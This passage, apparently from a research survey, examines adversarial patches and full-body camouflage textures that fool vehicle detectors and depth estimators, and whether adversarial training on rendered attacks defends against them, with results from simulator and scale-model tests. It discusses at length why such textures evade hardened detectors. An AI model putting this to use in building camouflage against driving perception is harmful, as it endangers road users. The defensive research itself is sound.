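We can roughly compare the perturbations by multiplying the number of pixels each one covers by the largest change permitted per pixel. The total is 800 × 64 = 51,200 brightness steps for the patch and about 5,000 × 127 = 635,000 for the texture, roughly twelve times as much. PBCAT's global noise can change each of the 10,000 pixels by up to 4 steps, which adds 40,000, about four-fifths of the patch's total. These totals can't predict a detector's score, because detectors respond to patterns rather than the total amount of change, but they make it less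 surprising that such faint noise changed the results so much in PBCAT's ablation.

### Attacks that a model has not met

Most research on unfamiliar attacks uses image classifiers and small photographs. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reproduces a typical set of results for CIFAR-10. One attack is bounded global noise. Another, called ℓ2, limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. A spatial attack shifts pixels slightly so that shapes bend. The figures are the percentage of images classified correctly:

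| Trained on | No attack | Bounded noise | ℓ2 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

The two noise attacks are similar, and training on either gives some protection against the other. Training on noise gives almost no protection against bending, and vice versa.

Transfer isn't always this poor. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ℓ2 attacks, then tested it against attackers who could also use a type of attack it hadn't been trained on. Accuracy was 66.7% against ℓ2 attacks alone, 66.5% when the attacker could choose between ℓ2 and shifting the image's colours, and 0.8% when the choice was between ℓ2 and bending shapes. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, adding bending to the attacker's options lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained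 on adversarial noise only from 49.6% to 34.3%. The damage from the same kind of new attack can therefore vary greatly between datasets, which is a good reason not to predict how vehicle detectors will do from results on classifiers.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that in one simple problem resistance to concentrated changes rules out resistance to diffuse ones. The task is to guess whether $y$ is +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which equals $y$ most of the time, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with average $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

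With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.02$, their sum averages 200 in the direction of $y$ and has a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change a single feature by 2 can reverse the strong feature but can shift the sum by at most 2. If the attacker may instead change every feature by up to 0.04, the strong feature keeps its sign, but the sum can shift by 400, enough to move its average to 200 in the wrong direction. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can average below 50% error over these two attacks, which is no better than always guessing +1.

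A patch resembles the concentrated attack. A detector could learn to withstand it by adding up weak evidence from all over the car, which would leave the detector vulnerable to a texture that alters the whole car at once. This is only an analogy, and the conflict is weaker in practice than the theorem suggests. When Tramèr and Boneh trained real networks on several attacks together, error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than when they trained on each attack separately. Noise training also improved Faster R-CNN's resistance to patches in Li and colleagues' tests, so the two kinds of robustness are compatible to some degree.

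Training on a much broader set of changes does better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trains against any kind of change that is small by a neural measure of visual similarity. Its classifier was more than twice as accurate as the next best model against a combination of five attacks unseen in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that the broad set contains much of what those attacks can do, so the result is consistent with the set argument. Full-body camouflage would fall outside the set, because the repainted car looks clearly different from the original.

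Another approach penalises the network when permitted changes to an image greatly alter its internal outputs. This raised Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's result in their spatial test from 0.8% to 34.4%, but lost three points on clean images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later used a similar penalty while training a model on a series of new attacks, and gained up to 7.9 points against the worst of them. Neither group tested detectors. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several attacks, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles, and describes the gains from all of them as limited.

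### Too little of the object left clean

A patch leaves most of a car uncovered, so a detector can still use the rest to recognize it. A texture that covers the bodywork removes much of that evidence. If this loss were the main reason detectors fail, any busy pattern over the whole surface should seriously impair detection.

In tests on people, covering the clothing did little harm unless the texture was optimised. When Zhang and colleagues dressed their rendered figures in random textures, the undefended Faster R-CNN still scored 88.5%, but an optimised texture covering the same clothing cut its score to 0.03%. The noise-trained detector scored 93.7% on the random texture and 6.0% on the optimised one. For vehicles, *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that random textures barely lowered the precision of almost all the detectors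 tested. In the simulator tests on EfficientDet-D0, however, a random pattern alone did much of the damage. Lost visual evidence probably matters for some detectors, but optimisation does far more of the damage.

Covering a larger area also gives the attacker more of the image to work with. Zhang and colleagues tested this effect separately with FNC, a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside the network and makes no assumption about patch size. They enlarged a square patch on people while keeping its resolution at 300 by 300 pixels, so the optimiser had no more values to choose. In a 100 by 100 box, the patch would have grown from 8% of the area to 18%. At the smaller size, FNC kept AP50 above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. At the larger size, patches optimised against FNC did as much damage as ordinary patches did to the undefended detector. FNC isn't adversarial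 training, but the result is good experimental evidence that area alone can overcome a defence.

### Learning to deal with patches instead of seeing better

A patch-trained network may learn what its training patches look like and discount them, without getting any better at recognising the object. The clearest evidence comes from *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021), which tested classifiers of 64 by 64 pixel photographs against universal patches, each of which has to work on many different images. A patch covered 14% of the picture.

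UAT, one of the defences tested, updates a single patch throughout training. The resulting network classified 41% of images correctly when the attack optimiser started from random pixels, 9% when it started from a piece of a photograph, and 15% when the patches were limited to smooth patterns. Training was supposed to cover all of these patches, since they had the same size, placement and permitted colours, but the network had learned to resist only the ones that its own training procedure tended to find.

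Metzen and colleagues then trained on a pool of 1,000 constantly changing patches, which began as pieces of photographs and were optimised to cause different wrong answers. Accuracy was 59% without a patch and 53% against the worst of their attacks. When the pool began as random pixels, accuracy against the worst attack fell to 23%. Much of the narrowness therefore came from a lack of variety in training. We can't tell from these figures whether the weaker networks had learned to recognise patches or had never been trained on the damaging ones. The shortcut that Chiang and colleagues suspected, in which a detector treats a patch as a sign of a person, fits the first explanation.

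Discounting suspicious areas is a good strategy when they lie beside the object. Metzen and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector with patches that covered 0.45% of the image. An attack lowered the ordinary detector's mAP from 41% to 9%, but the best hardened version still reached 38%. On a camouflaged car, the suspicious area is the car's body, and a detector that discounts it has only the glass, wheels and surroundings left to use. This is a plausible explanation of why patch training would fail on vehicles, but the experiments support only the part about patches.

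### Curvature, shading and distance

A detector trained on flat patches never has to recognise an attack pattern that curves round a wing, darkens in the shadow under a sill and changes shape from view to view. The CIFAR-10 results give some indirect support to this argument, since training on noise did not improve resistance to bending.

A separate point is that an adversarial pattern covering a whole object can work better than a flat one at steep viewing angles. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Beyond the Patch*, attacking a robot that uses a camera on its wrist to find its way to an object. They optimised either the flat top of a thin block or the whole surface of a bottle, in the same renderer, and counted how often the robot went to the adversarial object instead of its target. With the camera within 10 degrees of head-on, the flat pattern succeeded in 73%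 of trials and the solid object in 78%. At 70 to 90 degrees, the rates were 10.6% and 34.2%. They attribute the difference to the flat pattern shrinking from view at steep angles.

That explains why a texture is a stronger attack from many sides, but the robot had no defence, so it isn't evidence that curvature defeats patch training. Shading may even help the defender, since glare on metallic paint hid most of FCA's pattern in the simulator tests. No published experiment has tested a patch-trained detector on the same pattern wrapped round a car with and without shading, so this cause remains a conjecture.

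Changing distance is an even weaker explanation. From far away a camera sees only the coarse parts of a texture, while close up the fine detail matters too. But PBCAT scales its patches with the object, so a patch-trained detector's training already includes attacks of many sizes. The difficulty falls on the attacker, who needs one pattern that works at every distance. When Lee and colleagues optimised a pattern for all distances at once, the robot went to the wrong object in 73.7% of trials, compared with 80.4% when they started with distant views and moved closer.

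One experiment suggests that distance hurts hardened detectors. When Zhang and colleagues filmed people in adversarial clothes, most defences did better as the wearer moved away, but the noise-trained detector did not. They suggest that adversarial training might have made it worse at finding small objects. A patch-trained detector might have the same problem, but nobody has tested this.

### Why a bigger training patch may not help

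PBCAT's detector got worse when trained with larger patches, so enlarging patches that are too small may not help. Enlarging them also has a limit that more computing power cannot remove.

If a patch covers the whole bounding box and can take any colour, the attacker can fill it with a picture of empty road. The result is identical to a photograph of a road with no car on it, but the two images have different training labels, so no detector can get both right. Training on such images would teach the detector either to report cars on empty roads or to rely on the background, and the loss would stay high whatever it learned.

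Li and colleagues offer a similar guess about PBCAT, but it doesn't quite fit their experiment. Their larger patches were still faint and had half of their tiles missing, so much of the object should have remained visible. Poor optimisation of the attacks may have contributed as much. Metzen and colleagues trained with patches that completely replaced 14% of the image and lost little accuracy, which suggests that a better search for attacks might allow training with larger patches.

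A real camouflage can't erase a car in this way. Its pattern has to follow the bodywork, and it leaves the outline and the glass unchanged. Rendering the training attacks would keep them within those limits, but the renderer would have to run inside the training loop.

### One texture for every view

The argument so far makes the camouflage attacker look stronger in every respect, which isn't so. A training patch is optimised afresh for one photograph. A painted car has to fool the detector from every side, in all weathers, with the same paint. In symbols, with $\ell(T;c,w)$ for the detector's loss on texture $T$ seen from camera $c$ in weather $w$,

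$$\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{c,w}\big[\ell(T;c,w)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{c,w}\Big[\max_{T}\;\ell(T;c,w)\Big]$$

The left side is the painter's best result with a single texture. The right side is the best result for an imaginary attacker who can repaint the car before each photograph. Suppose one texture hides the car only from the front and another only from behind. If there is one photograph from each direction, the imaginary attacker can hide the car in both, but the painter can hide it in only one.

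Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove the same inequality for a single noise pattern added to many images. It holds because an attacker who may choose a new pattern for each image can always choose the same one. They also describe how different images require conflicting changes to a shared pattern. Ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a model for the stronger attacker who chooses a pattern for each image, was surprisingly effective against shared patterns.

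Their tests on street scenes, where the network had to label every pixel, indicate roughly how large the benefit is. They searched for the faintest shared pattern that produced a 95% error rate. For the ordinary network, 8.5 steps on the 255-step brightness scale were enough. The required strength rose to 25 steps after adversarial training, and to 47.8 after a version of the training that shares each pattern among several images.

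This inequality is the best theoretical reason to hope that patch training helps, but it holds only if both sides use the same set of attacks. Training on a new patch for each image therefore prepares a detector for one printed patch that has to work everywhere, but not for a texture that no patch could produce. Paint can also change a pixel by far more than 47.8 steps.

Mummadi and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality is useful only if training finds attacks close to the strongest possible. Metzen and colleagues later found that classifiers trained with either ordinary or shared adversarial training were only 6% accurate against the strongest universal patches.

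Full-body camouflage also avoids much of the conflict between views. A noise pattern covers the same pixels in every image, whereas a car's left and right doors never appear together, so the attacker can optimise them almost independently. The attacker also knows the car in advance and can break up its particular lines and colours, which a pattern meant for arbitrary photographs can't do. In simulation, the best textures lower YOLOv3's AP50 to between 1% and 3%, even though they have to work from every side.

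Defenders may do better to rely on the parts of a vehicle that are hard to paint. Duan and colleagues left the wheels, windows and lights of their simulated vehicle unaltered because detectors use them as cues. Patch training hides random parts of each vehicle, and PBCAT goes further by attacking the places where the detector is most sensitive. Either method could teach a detector to recognise a vehicle from the parts that remain visible, including a wheel and the roofline. No one has measured whether patch-trained detectors rely more on these parts, or whether a texture optimised against such a detector could still outweigh them.

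## What training on rendered attacks achieves

The most direct way to prepare a detector for painted vehicles is to train it on them. A renderer can wrap each training attack around the bodywork, which exposes the detector to textures that no small patch could produce. No published study appears to have optimised new whole-vehicle textures against a vehicle detector as it trains. Several have tried parts of this approach, from attacks on a flat image of a car to attacks on a 3D car model rendered from any angle.

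### A texture in the inner step

In the notation of the simulator attacks, rendered-attack training means solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{c,w}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta\big(M_c\odot R(G,T;c,w)+(1-M_c)\odot B_{c,w}\big),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ receives the rendered car on a street scene, and $y$ is the correct output. The inner step looks for the single texture that most degrades the current detector's performance, averaged over all views and weather. As the detector learns, textures that fooled it earlier may stop working, so the inner step has to be repeated throughout training. An attack renewed this way is called a regenerated attack.

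A fixed attack is much cheaper. The engineer optimises one texture $T_0$ against the original detector, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and then trains on pictures of it. With $x_{T,c,w}$ for the finished picture, this means

$$T_0=\arg\max_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{c,w}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x_{T,c,w}),y)\big],\qquad \min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{c,w}\big[\ell(f_{\theta}(x_{T_0,c,w}),y)\big]$$

The training step no longer maximizes the loss over textures, so there is no guarantee for textures other than $T_0$. If $T_0$ has orange zigzags, the detector can reach a low loss by learning that orange zigzags mean "car", and it will be no better prepared for blue spots.

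### A flat board seen from many angles

The best results with regenerated attacks come from depth estimation, in which a network estimates from a single photograph how far away each pixel is. A driverless car can use this instead of a laser scanner, and an attacker may try to make a vehicle ahead look farther away than it is. Cheng, Liang and colleagues hardened two such networks in *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023). Cheng, Han and colleagues extended the work to more attacks and objects in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024).

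They considered altering three-dimensional objects directly, but this would have required a high-fidelity simulator and a powerful renderer. They used a flat board instead, carrying a photograph of the car cut out along its outline and scaled to the size of the real car's rear. The program places the board 5 to 10 metres from the camera, turns it by up to 30 degrees either way, and draws it into a frame from KITTI, a collection of street videos. A point $p$ metres to the side of the board's centre and $q$ metres above or below it has the position

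$$X=p\cos\alpha,\qquad Y=q,\qquad Z=z_c+p\sin\alpha$$

relative to the camera, where $z_c$ is the distance to the board and $\alpha$ its angle. The point's place in the picture depends on $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$. For a board 1.8 metres wide, 5 metres away and turned by 30 degrees, the nearer half comes out about 20% wider than the farther half, which is correct perspective for a flat surface.

The networks learn without measured distances, so Cheng and colleagues needed another way to detect wrong estimates. They draw the same board into a second frame, taken from a slightly different position. Near objects shift more between the two frames than distant ones, so shifting the second frame's pixels according to correct distance estimates reproduces the first frame. If the attack has made the car look too distant, its pixels don't shift far enough and the reconstructed car is distorted. Training reduces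 this distortion.

The attack may change up to a tenth of the object's pixels, anywhere on the object and by any amount. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also trained networks on noise that covers the whole object but changes each pixel by at most 10% of the brightness range. They then attacked each network afresh, with full access to it, on 100 street scenes. The figures are errors in metres for Monodepth2, a widely used depth network. Each is the average difference between the estimates with and without the attack:

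| Attack on the object | Original | Trained on a tenth of pixels | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth of pixels | 4.71 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| One tenth of pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| One fifth of pixels | 8.83 | 0.34 | 2.33 |
| One third of pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 |
| Noise, up to 10% of range | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Noise, up to 20% of range | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 |
| Patch on a tenth of the object | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

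These results are much better than those of PBCAT's patch-only detector, and they offer some hope for training on partial attacks. The network trained against attacks on a tenth of the pixels remained robust when the attacker could change a third of them, and it resisted faint noise over the whole object about as well as the network trained on noise. One likely reason is that the altered pixels could be anywhere on the car, whereas a patch confines them to one square. Repainting a car is still a much larger change than any attack in the table, because it alters nearly every pixel of the bodywork and can alter each by more than 20%.

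Cheng and colleagues used only ten optimisation steps to generate the noise, and Chiang and colleagues' detectors had failed against longer attacks. A second noise attack, APGD, did no better at the 10% limit, with errors of 10.22 metres on the original network and 0.93 metres on the hardened one. That is reassuring, but it doesn't replace a test with many more steps.

### How much the viewing angle contributed

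Turning the board during training made little difference. The error under the one-tenth attack was 0.27 metres when the board always faced the camera and 0.25 metres when it turned by up to 30 degrees either way. Leaving out the board and attacking the street photographs directly raised the error to 0.82 metres. Most of the benefit of drawing an object therefore came from practising on an attacked car, and very little came from seeing it at different angles. The tests covered the same 60-degree range, so they did not measure how well the network works from the side.

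Protection was weaker on objects that Cheng and colleagues had not used in training. They trained with a board carrying a black SUV, and new attacks on that SUV caused an error of 0.25 metres. The error was 0.65 metres for a blue saloon, 1.41 for a white saloon, 1.57 for a grey SUV and 1.62 for a traffic barrier. The original network's errors on these four objects were between 4.3 and 6.4 metres. Training a detector on one rendered car is therefore likely to protect other car models less well, and rendering several would be better.

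In a road test, Cheng and colleagues fixed a printed patch to the back of a real car and filmed it while driving. The original network's depth map had a hole where the patch was, but the hardened network's map, made from the same footage, did not. They published pictures and a video but no error figures. Because both networks saw the same patch, the test is weak evidence of how the hardened one would handle a patch made specially for it.

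*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) provides such a test. Its attack optimises a patch's shape and position as well as its colours. The patch was weaker against Cheng and colleagues' hardened network than against the original, but still caused errors. The hardened network also made considerable errors on a car with no patch, which conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding that hardening barely reduces accuracy. The evidence is again a set of pictures, so the size of either effect is unknown.

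### Why a board is not a car

Cheng and colleagues describe the board as a limitation and leave glare, reflections and shadows to future work. They expect the board to cause only small errors, because most physical attacks at the time were patches on flat surfaces. That assumption is reasonable for patches but excludes full-body camouflage.

If a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long is seen from 30 degrees off its rear, then, ignoring perspective, the rear has an apparent width of 1.8 × cos 30°, or 1.56 metres, and the side has 4.5 × sin 30°, or 2.25 metres. The side, which a flat board doesn't have, therefore makes up more than half of the car's apparent width.

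Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, attacked depth networks with a texture over the whole vehicle. Their method, 3D2Fool, repeats a small square pattern over the bodywork. It optimises the pattern on 8,400 CARLA images, with added shadow, glare, rain and fog. They also took patterns from earlier patch attacks, retrained them on the same images and repeated them over the car in the same way. The figures are again errors in metres:

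| Surface of the car | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | Manydepth | Robustdepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Random colours | 3.07 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Strongest patch pattern, repeated | 6.88 | 6.05 | 3.13 | 0.95 |
| 3D2Fool | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | 2.24 |

On a car's body, a pattern designed as a flat patch degraded Monodepth2's depth estimates only about half as much as one designed to cover the car. Zheng and colleagues attribute the patch patterns' weaker effect to warping on the bodywork and to weather that the older methods had not allowed for. In a small physical test, they wrapped their own texture round a 1:24 model Tesla and measured errors of 10 to 11 metres.

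Damage to the depth map also impairs detection, because some systems turn the map into a cloud of points and look for vehicles in that. According to the supplement to the 3D2Fool paper (2024), one such detector found the ordinary car in 82% of frames in cloudy weather and the camouflaged car in 4%. In fog, the rates were 78% and 3%.

Robustdepth had by far the smallest errors. Its training used simulated bad weather but no adversarial attacks, so varied training images may give some protection by themselves. If the texture was tuned mainly on Monodepth2, part of the difference is due to the attack being weaker on other networks.

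Neither the paper nor its supplement tests a network with adversarial training, and nobody seems to have run 3D2Fool against Cheng and colleagues' hardened networks since. The test should be fairly easy, because both teams worked on Monodepth2 and DepthHints and released their code. The hardened networks may do poorly, because the board attacks never went beyond 30 degrees. 3D2Fool caused its largest errors, over 20 metres, at 60 to 120 and 230 to 300 degrees, which are apparently views of the car's two sides.

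### One stored adversarial car

In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) used a solid object in training but did not regenerate the attack. The detectors they studied place a three-dimensional box round each road user. Their adversarial object is a car represented by a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. Adding up colours along each line of sight produces a picture of the car from any angle, and gradients flow back through the sum. They kept the car's shape fixed and optimised only its texture.

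Unlike ordinary camouflage, the adversarial car is meant to lower the detector's confidence in everything around it as well as in itself. On BEVDet, one of six detectors tested, it cut mAP from 30.7% to 13.2%. A pasted car with ordinary paint cut mAP to 23.4%, because the car blocks the view of other objects and because the ground-truth labels omit it, so a correct detection of it counts as a false alarm. Roughly two fifths of the loss therefore did not come from the adversarial texture.

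Li and colleagues considered regenerating the attack during training and judged it too expensive. They took one finished adversarial car, stored a large number of pictures of it in different positions, and pasted them into 30% of the training images. The results include mAP and the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the accuracy of each box's position, size and other properties:

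| Test images | mAP, ordinary | mAP, retrained | NDS, ordinary | NDS, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial car | 24.8% | 25.5% | 30.4% | 31.1% |
| The car used in retraining | 13.2% | 18.1% | 22.4% | 26.4% |
| A new car made the same way | not given | 13.0% | not given | 22.8% |

Retraining recovered about five points of mAP against the stored car, in positions and scenes that were new to the detector. Against a new adversarial car, the retrained detector scored 13.0%, almost exactly what the ordinary detector scored against the old one. Li and colleagues blame the fixed training attack, and the result fits the formula, which gives no guarantee for other textures. This is the clearest evidence available that a correct three-dimensional rendering isn't enough, because the detector was trained on a solid car seen from many sides and still gained nothing measurable against a second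 car of the same kind.

The gain on clean images is less certain. The ordinary detector's scores under attack match those the paper reports elsewhere for BEVDet, but its clean mAP is 24.8%, compared with 30.7% for BEVDet there. A 0.7-point gain over a baseline about six points lower than expected may not hold for a fully trained detector.

Adapting the method to camouflage may also require changing the labels. If the training labels leave out the pasted car, as the test labels do, the detector learns to ignore it and detect the objects around it. To defend against camouflage, the detector has to find the painted car itself, so each rendered vehicle needs its own box in the labels.

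### An unexamined claim about camouflage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing the question about vehicle detectors in *PhyCamo*. They optimise a texture over a whole car in CARLA and state in the abstract that adversarial training with it can make detectors more robust.

Most camouflage attacks target only a detector's final output. PhyCamo also attacks the encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into internal features. It optimises the texture so that the features of a picture of the painted car move away from those of the ordinary car and towards those of a road without a car. An image generator extends the backgrounds so that the car can appear smaller and farther away, and random changes to the input stop the texture from fitting one network too closely.

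Zhang and colleagues report AP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure than AP50. A texture made for YOLOv3 lowered that detector's score from 86.3% to 3.2%, YOLOv5's from 83.3% to 15.3%, Faster R-CNN's from 80.5% to 17.4% and RetinaNet's from 81.6% to 38.9%. A texture made with ACTIVE's loss also lowered YOLOv3's score to 3.2% but transferred less well to the other three detectors. They replaced ACTIVE's renderer with FCA's to compare the losses alone, so the figures can't be used to rank the complete attacks.

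The paper's sixth research question is about adversarial training, but the paper leaves the answer to an online supplement and gives no figures, so the claim can't be assessed from the published text. It also omits whether the training textures changed as the detector learned and whether the test used a texture optimised against the retrained detector. These details decided the outcome in Adv3D. If training and testing shared one texture, a large improvement would be easy to obtain and would mean little. The same applies to Zhou and colleagues' suggestion of training on RAUCA's camouflage, if the texture stays fixed.

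### Regenerating the viewpoint instead of the paint

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training does put a three-dimensional renderer inside the training loop. Ruan, Dong and colleagues describe it in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). The attacker may not touch the object's surface and chooses only where the camera stands:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(G,y)}\Big[\max_{c}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(R(G;c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

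The inner step searches for camera positions from which the network misrecognises the object. Standard NeRFs are slow to build and render, so Ruan and colleagues use Instant-NGP, a much faster version.

This inner step is far easier to solve because a camera position has only a few parameters, while a texture can have hundreds of thousands. The training should help with one part of the camouflage problem. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, the camouflage worked from above partly because the view was unfamiliar to the detector. A detector that copes with steep views would remove this advantage, but it would still not have trained on adversarial textures.

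### What a thousand textures would cost

Optimising a full-body texture takes much more computation than optimising a patch, because the texture has to work from every side. Liang and colleagues went through 20,000 images three times, so one texture took 60,000 image passes, each with its own rendering and detector run. Zhou and colleagues went through RAUCA's 40,960 images five times, or 204,800 passes.

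COCO's standard training set has about 118,000 images, and a common training schedule goes through it 12 times, for a total of about 1.4 million image passes. Re-optimising the texture 1,000 times during training would add 60 million passes with Liang and colleagues' recipe, about 42 times as many as the ordinary training takes, and 205 million with RAUCA's.

Even 1,000 textures is not many. At 16 images per weight update, the schedule has about 89,000 updates, so each texture would have to be used for about 89 of them. Ordinary adversarial training creates a new attack for every update, which would take over 5 billion passes here.

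One iteration of Liang and colleagues' full method took 0.143 seconds on an A100, a powerful graphics card. If each iteration handled a single image, one texture would take roughly 2.4 hours and a thousand would take roughly 99 days. Larger batches or more cards would shorten this. A large laboratory could do this much computing, but most of the academic groups that publish in this field probably could not.

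### Cheaper ways to regenerate a texture

The full optimisation starts from random colours every time, which wastes computation when the detector has changed only slightly. An engineer could instead keep the old texture and improve it slightly at each weight update. With the gradient reuse that PBCAT adopted from FreeAT, one backward pass would provide the gradients for updating both the detector and the texture. If every training image contained a rendered car, the 1.4 million passes of ordinary training would include as many texture updates as about 24 full optimisations, and rendering would account for most of the added computation.

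A single texture may keep adapting to the detector during training without ever covering other patterns, as happened with the single patch in one of Metzen and colleagues' experiments. The natural remedy would be a varied pool of textures, since a pool of patches worked better for them.

Another option is to compute a new texture for each training picture instead of keeping the paint job consistent across pictures. Ten steps per picture would add about 14 million passes to the COCO schedule, a quarter of the compute needed for a thousand full textures. If the search were good enough, robustness to this stronger attack would carry over to real painted cars. However, the attack may be too strong. With one known camera position, the optimiser could paint the doors to look like the street behind them, which no real car could keep up as it moved. Training on such pictures might reduce accuracy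 without preparing the detector for anything an attacker could build.

A fixed library of textures is a middle option between these and Adv3D. Making a hundred textures with Liang and colleagues' recipe would take 6 million passes, and the engineer could make them in advance for several detectors and vehicles. It is not known whether a hundred fixed textures would generalise where one did not, but testing this would take a manageable amount of compute.

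Rendering can also take less computation, because much of the scene stays the same when the paint changes. A defender can store the street, the car's outline and the light falling on it once, then reuse them for every texture. Zhou and colleagues sped up the training of their lighting network in a similar way, by rendering vehicle images in advance and sharing lighting calculations between them. They did this to build an attack, but a defender could use the same methods.

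Cheng and colleagues' board still needs the least computing time of the methods that regenerate attacks. Fine-tuning took about 10 hours on one graphics card, and training from scratch took about 70. A box with separate pictures on its sides, rear and roof would add the missing surfaces without a full renderer, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### Accuracy on ordinary vehicles

Training on rendered attacks has so far reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning raised Monodepth2's average error on ordinary KITTI images from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. Training from scratch gave more protection, especially against stronger attacks, but raised the error to 2.47 metres, 16% above the original. Adv3D's retrained detector lost no accuracy on clean images.

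These small losses may not carry over to regenerated full-body textures. Adv3D trained on a single fixed car, which is an easy addition to a training set, and the board attacks left at least nine tenths of the car's pixels unchanged. To recognise a car in any paint, a detector must rely less on colour and surface detail, which help distinguish an ordinary car from a skip or a garden shed. Some loss seems likely, perhaps as more false alarms on brightly patterned objects.

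A detector trained on rendered images could also learn a shortcut. Li and colleagues point out that their pasted cars are lit differently from the street around them. A detector could learn to report a car wherever it finds that mismatch, much like the shortcut that Chiang and colleagues suspected with patches. It would then do well on rendered tests and fail on a real painted car, which has no mismatch. Pasting in rendered non-vehicle objects with the same lighting and equally strange textures would make the shortcut less useful.

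## Physical tests from scale models to a full-size car

A texture that hides a car in a simulator also has to work once it is printed, fitted to a vehicle and seen in real daylight. Wrapping a whole car is expensive, so most researchers print their textures for a scale model. None of the physical tests below used an adversarially trained detector. They show how strong the attacks are outside the simulator, which helps in judging what a defence must withstand and how far to trust digital tests of it.

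### Camouflage on model cars

Suryanto and colleagues tested ACTIVE on two 3D-printed Tesla Model 3s at a scale of 1:10. One had ordinary paint and the other a pattern made for YOLOv3. They took 240 phone photographs of each, in five places, from eight directions, three ranges of distance and two ranges of camera height. Lyu and colleagues tested CNCA on 1:12 models of the Audi E-Tron, with 96 photographs of each. The figures are AP50:

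| Test | Detector | Ordinary model | Camouflaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE, 1:10 | YOLOv3 | 90.8% | 8.8% |
| ACTIVE, 1:10 | EfficientDet-D2 | 96.3% | 26.3% |
| ACTIVE, 1:10 | YOLOv7 | 95.0% | 48.8% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | YOLOv3 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | SSD | 70.4% | 23.7% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | RetinaNet | 91.7% | 69.2% |

Nearly all of ACTIVE's figures are multiples of 1/240, so each is probably just the share of photographs in which the detector found the car. If so, YOLOv3 missed the ordinary model in 22 photographs and the camouflaged one in 219.

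Both textures lowered YOLOv3's AP50 more on scale models than in simulation. ACTIVE lowered it by 82 points on the scale model, compared with 63 on unfamiliar cars in the simulator, and CNCA by 34 points, compared with 23. Neither team reports testing a scale model with a random pattern, so some of the drop may come from the odd colours alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested PhyCamo on a 1:64 Audi, which is about 8 centimetres long. The attack succeeded 75.2% of the time against YOLOv3 and 80.1% against Mask R-CNN, compared with 96.7% and 69.1% in simulation. These physical results need some caution because the paper's table and text disagree. The table gives success rates of 75.2% for YOLOv3 and 75.1% for Faster R-CNN, but the text gives averages of 90.3% and 80.7% without explaining the difference. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that PhyCamo can't handle how a texture blurs as the camera's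 distance changes.

The test in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it includes a random pattern. The method, PAV-Camou, draws the street and the uncovered parts of the car with a realistic renderer and the camouflaged parts with a differentiable one. It also rearranges the flat texture map so that the printed sheets stretch as little as possible over the curved bodywork.

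A 1:20 scale model of a Chevrolet Impala was filmed on a turntable from two heights, level with the car and 20 degrees above it. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found the car. PAV-Camou's texture was designed to fool Faster R-CNN.

| Surface of the model | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 62.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| Random pattern | 81.8% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 69.3% |
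| FCA | 68.2% | 28.4% | 87.5% | 54.5% |
| PAV-Camou | 9.1% | 1.1% | 70.5% | 20.5% |
| PAV-Camou, texture map not rearranged | 45.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% | 47.7% |
| PAV-Camou, differentiable renderer only | 50.0% | 78.4% | 77.3% | 39.8% |

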